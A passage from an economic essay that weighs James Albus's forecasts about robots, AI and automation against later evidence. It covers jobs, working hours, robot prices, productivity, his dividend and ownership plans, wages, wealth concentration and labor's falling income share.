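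One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by about 0.4 percentage points compared with less exposed zones. After allowing for the benefits of cheaper goods to other areas, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a national loss of 0.2 points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. Over the whole period, that came to roughly 400,000 jobs. This is much worse than Albus expected, since the loss remained after the economy had had years to create other work. But the national figure is less certain than the local one, because comparing zones only shows which places did worse than others. To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo also needed a model of trade between zones.

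Germany's experience was different. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner applied a similar method to Germany from 1994 to 2014. They found no overall loss of employment, because new jobs in services made up for those lost in manufacturing. An earlier version of their study put the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot, the same ratio as in Hunt and Hunt's forecast. Most workers already in manufacturing stayed with their employer, sometimes in a new role, but firms hired fewer young people. Hunt and Hunt had also predicted that newcomers to the labor market might find "more and more factory gates closed".

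Robots may even have raised employment in Japan. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, used differences in robot prices between industries from 1978 to 2017 and found that one more robot per thousand workers increased employment by about 2%. Japanese manufacturers exported much of what they made, so cheaper production could bring in orders from abroad. Aron mentioned Japanese economists who feared that robots would cause unemployment in the 1990s. Unemployment did rise then, but the rise followed a financial crash, and Japan's robot stock had stopped growing by the end of the decade.

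These results are closer to Albus's 1981 position than to either a jobs disaster or a painless change. Robots did not cause mass unemployment anywhere, and exporting countries did best. But American workers in the places most exposed to robots did not simply move into new industries, as he had assumed they would.

### Office work and young people

Albus later warned about machines that replace the human brain, so artificial intelligence in offices tests his warning more closely than welding robots do. The evidence in 2026 was mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but saw no clear fall in total employment.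 Head Topics (2026) reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affected.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Most of the gap came from people employers never hired. The report named AI only as a possible cause, and higher interest rates or a correction after heavy hiring in 2021 and 2022 could produce a similar gap. If AI is responsible, the damage will show up late in unemployment figures based on layoffs, because those figures leave out graduates who never get a first job.

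### The shorter working week

In the OTA paper, Albus suggested that people could cut their working week from 40 hours to 30, 20 or even 10 as robots took over more of the work. This could begin after "a decade or so", once robots were making a significant difference to productivity, and eventually all work could be voluntary. He said people would first need to own a share of the machines.

The American working week has hardly changed since 1981. Production and other non-managerial workers in private industry averaged about 35 hours a week then and about 34 in 2025, and full-time workers still work 40 or more. Productivity growth alone does not appear to shorten the week. The factory week fell from about 60 hours around 1890 to about 40 by 1940, under pressure from unions and later federal law, then stayed there while output per hour kept rising.

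People did gain free time in another way, by spending fewer years of their lives at work. *How to Live Happily with Robots* reports that American adults average about five hours a day of paid work and housework combined, because only around 40% of people aged 15 and over are at work at any time. Many of the others are studying or retired, and pensions and family support let them live without a wage. Albus wanted dividends to do the same for everyone.

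Comparisons between countries show no simple link between robots and leisure either. German workers average about 26 hours a week over the whole year, partly because they have long holidays and many work part-time. South Korea has the most robots per manufacturing worker in the world, but its workers average about 36 hours on the same measure. Albus's forecast of a 10- or 20-hour week remains untested because no country has met his condition on ownership. His shorter-term hope, that robots would start to shorten the week within a decade or so, has failed.

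## Did machines make the economy grow and spread wealth as he predicted?

In the OTA paper, Albus wrote that unless trends changed drastically, the United States would have too few robots to affect national productivity before 2000. After that, he expected factories to start building other factories. He thought the cost of equipment might fall as fast as computing costs had, and that the technology could make everyone rich within two centuries.

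Albus was right about the years before 2000. Output per hour in American business grew about 1.5% a year in the 1980s and 2.2% in the 1990s. Growth sped up after 1995, but economists traced most of the acceleration to computers and communications equipment. The country had only 90,000 robots, too few to be a likely cause.

The two-century forecast is less bold than it sounds. American output per person has grown about 1.8% a year since 1981, after inflation. At that rate it would be about 35 times as high after 200 years, so the average person could become rich without any robot revolution. The forecast's harder requirement is that everyone become rich, which also depends on how people share the output.

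### The price of a robot

If prices had fallen by 20% a year, the rate Albus took from computing, a robot system that cost $100,000 in 2000 would have cost less than $400 in 2025. He tied the fall to the arrival of automatic factories, so he was not predicting a price for any particular year. He kept the idea for the rest of his life, suggesting in the 2011 book that manufactured goods might eventually be as cheap as the things living organisms grow.

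Robot prices have fallen much more slowly. Freeman (2018) collected several estimates in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that the price of a robot in six rich countries roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, falling about 4.5% a year. Adjusted for quality, the price fell to about a fifth of its 1990 level, or 10% a year. A 20% annual fall would have left it at 3.5% of that level. From 2005 to the mid-2010s, the price of American robots fell 6 to 9% a year after inflation.

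The Boston Consulting Group estimated the cost of a complete robotic system, including the engineering and project management. It fell from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014, when Albus's rate would have brought it down to about $24,000. These figures help explain why costs did not collapse. People still plan each installation, design the equipment around the robot and program it, and their pay does not fall every year. If a share *s* of the cost falls by 20% a year and the rest stays the same, the cost after *n* years, as a fraction of the original, is

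*1 − s + s × 0.8ⁿ*.

If *s* is one half, the system can never cost less than half its original price. Savings would compound as Albus imagined only if machines took over nearly all the work of designing, making and installing other machines.

Bela Gold, who warned at the 1981 workshop that major technologies almost always deliver less than people expect, also expected modest savings because direct wages seldom made up more than 15 to 25% of a manufacturer's costs. If output per hour rises by 10% and hourly pay by 5%, the wage cost of each unit falls by about 5%. When wages are a fifth of all costs, that makes the product only about 1% cheaper. The firm must also pay for the robots and for specialists to look after them, and a firm with only a few robots cannot keep those specialists busy.

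Gold's arithmetic applies to a single firm. The prices that firm pays for materials and machines also cover its suppliers' wages, which would shrink too if every supplier automated. This is a good answer to Gold in the long run, but it requires automating mining, transport and construction as well as factories. Carmakers have used robots more heavily than almost any other industry, yet the average new car in the United States cost about $50,000 in late 2025, many times the value of its metal, plastic and glass.

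Prices did fall steeply for products that are mostly electronics. The official American price index for television sets, which allows for improvements in quality, fell by about 96% in the two decades after 1997, or roughly 15% a year. The price of AI fell even faster. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) estimates that the price of using a language model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Albus's forecast of a 20% fall each year greatly underestimated the decline for machine reasoning and greatly overestimated it for robots.

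### What robots added to productivity

Graetz and Michaels also made the best-known estimate of how robots affected productivity. In *Robots at Work* (2018), they compared 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, when the average number of robots per million hours worked rose from 0.58 to 1.48. A simple comparison could mislead, because industries that are growing fast for other reasons may also buy more robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore used the jobs people did in each industry in 1980, before robots were common, to predict where robots would be most useful. For example, robots could take over more work in an industry where many people had been welding or painting.

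Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated a similar annual contribution from steam power in Britain between 1850 and 1910. Without the additional robots, by Graetz and Michaels's estimate, output per hour in 2007 would have been about 5% lower. Gold had objected that gains in output per hour may come from more equipment rather than from labor, but Graetz and Michaels also found an increase in total factor productivity, which compares output with labor and capital together. They found that robots also lowered the prices of the goods produced.

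The estimated effect of robots is larger than Albus's reasoning implied. He thought even a million robots would be too few to matter nationally, and the 17 countries together had well under a million. But the estimate may include some of the effect of other machines the same industries were buying, such as computer-controlled machine tools. Graetz and Michaels also found signs that each further increase in robot use brought a smaller gain, whereas Albus expected gains to build on each other.

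American factories used about twice as many robots in 2024 as in 2010, but their output per hour hardly changed. Robots may have prevented a decline, and official statistics may miss some improvements in products. Even so, this record gives little support to the idea of compounding gains, or to Albus's expectation that productivity in automated industry would grow "virtually without limit". Manufacturing employs less than 9% of American workers outside farming, as Freeman notes, so even a large gain there would have a limited effect on the whole economy.

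### Growth from building AI and from using it

The American economy was growing quickly in late 2026. Axios (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the government had raised its growth estimate partly because of business investment in AI. Building a data center adds to gross domestic product (GDP) during construction, even if its computers never prove useful. If AI makes workers more productive, the effect appears later, as more output per hour.

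Much of the growth so far has come from building the machines. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though it was about 4% of GDP. The net contribution was smaller, because much of the equipment was imported and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

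Evidence from actual use points to more modest gains. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. That is above the average of about 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 but below the 2.7% average from 2000 to 2007. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, asked American workers how much time AI saved them. From the answers, they calculated that AI might have raised productivity by up to 1.3% since late 2022, or less than half a percentage point a year. The actual gain may be smaller, because workers may not have spent all the time they saved on more work, but the AI systems of 2026 can do much more than those in the survey.

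None of this resembles the growth Albus hoped for. In his ideal world, average income would rise by more than 5% every year, doubling in about 14 years.

### The plan behind the hopeful future

Albus's hopeful forecast depended on a plan for sharing the income from machines. In the 1976 version, a National Mutual Fund would borrow from the central bank, invest in private industry, and pay every adult an equal dividend from the profits. Compulsory saving would keep the new spending from raising prices.

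The 2011 version gave each person their own investments. Under the Personal Investment Program, Albus proposed that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, issue credit to local banks for ordinary people to borrow and invest in approved funds. Profits would repay the loans and provide dividends. If someone borrowed $100,000 at 3% interest, the fund earned 7% a year, and all of the profit went toward the debt, the borrower would repay the loan in about 19 years and then receive $7,000 a year. That fits the three or four decades Albus allowed for the plan to work, but if the fund did badly, somebody would have to bear the loss.

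The main economic objection is inflation, because the borrowed money would be spent on machines and buildings before they produced additional goods. Albus's answer was the Personal Savings Program, which would withhold part of people's pay, taking more from high earners, and convert it into five-year bonds at market interest rates. The government would adjust the deductions monthly, using a formula based on inflation indicators.

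This could work for a time. If the loans add $1 trillion of investment spending and the deductions remove $1 trillion of consumer spending, total demand stays the same. But people would be paying for the new capital by consuming less, much as if they had bought shares out of their wages. When the bonds matured, their owners could spend the money, so the government would have to withhold more unless output had grown enough by then. In 1940, John Maynard Keynes proposed similar compulsory saving to restrain wartime prices in Britain. The British government adopted a limited version and was still repaying the money in the early 1970s.

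A shortage of credit probably wasn't holding automation back, either. Albus thought that converting the world's industry to robots would cost as much as all existing industrial wealth and would severely strain the supply of capital. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, nobody at the 1981 workshop described lack of capital as an important obstacle to robots. If the participants were right, his plan might have changed who owned the machines without making the economy grow much faster.

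Albus called the impact of his economic ideas "slight". Alaska has paid its residents equal dividends since 1982, but from a fund built on oil revenue. A 2025 federal law provides $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, which is far too little to live on. Freeman, who wanted to expand employee ownership for much the same reasons as Albus, reported that the share of private-sector jobs at firms with employee share-ownership plans had leveled off at only about 10%.

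### Wages and poverty

Albus predicted that wages would fall, but the median full-time worker earned about a tenth more per week in 2025 than in 2011, after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The decades before his book fit his argument better. Median full-time earnings, adjusted for inflation, were no higher in 2014 than in 1979, although output per hour had risen by more than 60%.

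Economists disagree about whether automation should lower wages. As Freeman recounts, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, argued in 1965 that both labor-saving and capital-saving technology would raise wages in a well-functioning market. Freeman thought this held as long as machines mainly took over heavy, routine work and people moved into jobs that needed judgment. But a machine that could do everything a worker does would be like another worker competing for the same jobs. Firms would still hire people for the work they did relatively cheaply, but possibly at very low pay.

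In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that automation, which hurt people in routine jobs most, accounted for 50 to 70% of the changes in relative pay among groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. Others put more weight on weaker unions, imports, and a minimum wage that lagged behind prices. The evidence on robots alone is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found, in an early version of their study of American commuting zones, that one more robot per thousand workers lowered local wages by 0.25 to 0.5%, while Graetz and Michaels found that wages grew faster in the industries that adopted more robots. Automation probably held back some workers' pay, but it has not caused the general decline in wages that Albus expected.

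Poverty has fallen since he wrote. The Census Bureau's official rate dropped from 15.0% in 2011 to 10.6% in 2024. Economists mostly credit the long recovery in employment after the 2008 financial crisis and give little credit to automation. Albus also said that income from sources other than a job can reduce poverty quickly, and a broader Census measure, which counts taxes and government benefits, supports him. It fell to a record low of 7.8% in 2021, when the government sent cash to most households and increased payments to parents, and rose to 12.4% the next year after those payments ended. However, the money came from the government's budget rather than from dividends.

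### Wealth

His prediction that a few owners would become fabulously wealthy has come true. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of American households held about 23% of household wealth in 1989 and almost 32% in 2025. The poorest half held about 2.5% in 2025, less than in 1989 but more than in 2011, when falling house prices had left them with almost nothing. The richest 10% own close to 90% of the shares that households hold directly or through mutual funds.

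Automation explains part of this. Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo argued in *Uneven Growth* (2022) that automation raises the return on wealth, so owners' fortunes grow faster while wages may stagnate. Albus made a similar argument. In their model, automation accounts for some of the rise in American inequality. Other economists emphasize lower taxes on high incomes, falling interest rates that raised the price of shares, and the higher saving rates of rich people.

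Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson (2025), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, studied why American shares rose so much in value between 1989 and 2017. They attributed about 40% of the increase to a shift of income to shareholders, mostly from workers, and only 25% to economic growth. This matches the pattern Albus described, although robots may not have caused the shift.

### Labor's share of income

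The strongest support for his pessimistic forecast is the decline in workers' share of national income. The International Business Times (2026) reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output, in the third quarter of 2026. The full year was on course to be the first below 50% since records began in 1929. The share had been about 58% in 1970, 57% in 1981 and 53% in 2011.

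The remainder includes the earnings of self-employed people, some taxes, and depreciation, which is the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out, so not all of it goes to rich owners. Depreciation grows when firms buy more computers and software, because these need replacing sooner than buildings do.

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) attributes about half of the worldwide decline in labor's share of income to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which encouraged firms to use capital instead of workers. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor and colleagues, 2020) finds that sales moved toward very large, profitable companies that spend a smaller part of their revenue on wages. Other explanations include the movement of factory work abroad and employers' greater bargaining power. *The Elusive Explanation for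 the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) points out that the separate estimates add up to more than the whole decline, so some must be too large or overlap. Albus predicted the direction correctly, and automation is a plausible cause, but nobody knows how much of the decline it explains.

### Growth and spending

Albus also expected growth to slow as workers lost the income to buy what the machines made. The American economy grew about 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2000 and has averaged a little over 2% since then. But much of the slowdown came before his book, and the slowdown has other causes. In *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, John Fernald and colleagues (2017) attributed the weak growth after the financial crisis mainly to slow productivity growth and a smaller share of adults in the workforce. If automation had been replacing workers quickly, productivity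 should have been growing fast.

Owners have also spent more than Albus assumed. Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's Analytics, estimated that the highest-earning 10% of Americans accounted for about half of consumer spending in 2025. Technology companies, meanwhile, were investing their profits in data centers. An economy can evidently grow for some time on spending by rich households and investment by large firms.

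His argument about demand may still be partly right. In *Indebted Demand* (2021), Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi argued that rich households save so much of their income that the economy relies on everyone else and the government to borrow and spend it. Borrowing supports demand at first, but the interest payments later move income back to the savers. On that account, debt can postpone the shortage of customers that Albus predicted, and low interest rates can postpone it further, as they did for most of 2008 to 2022.
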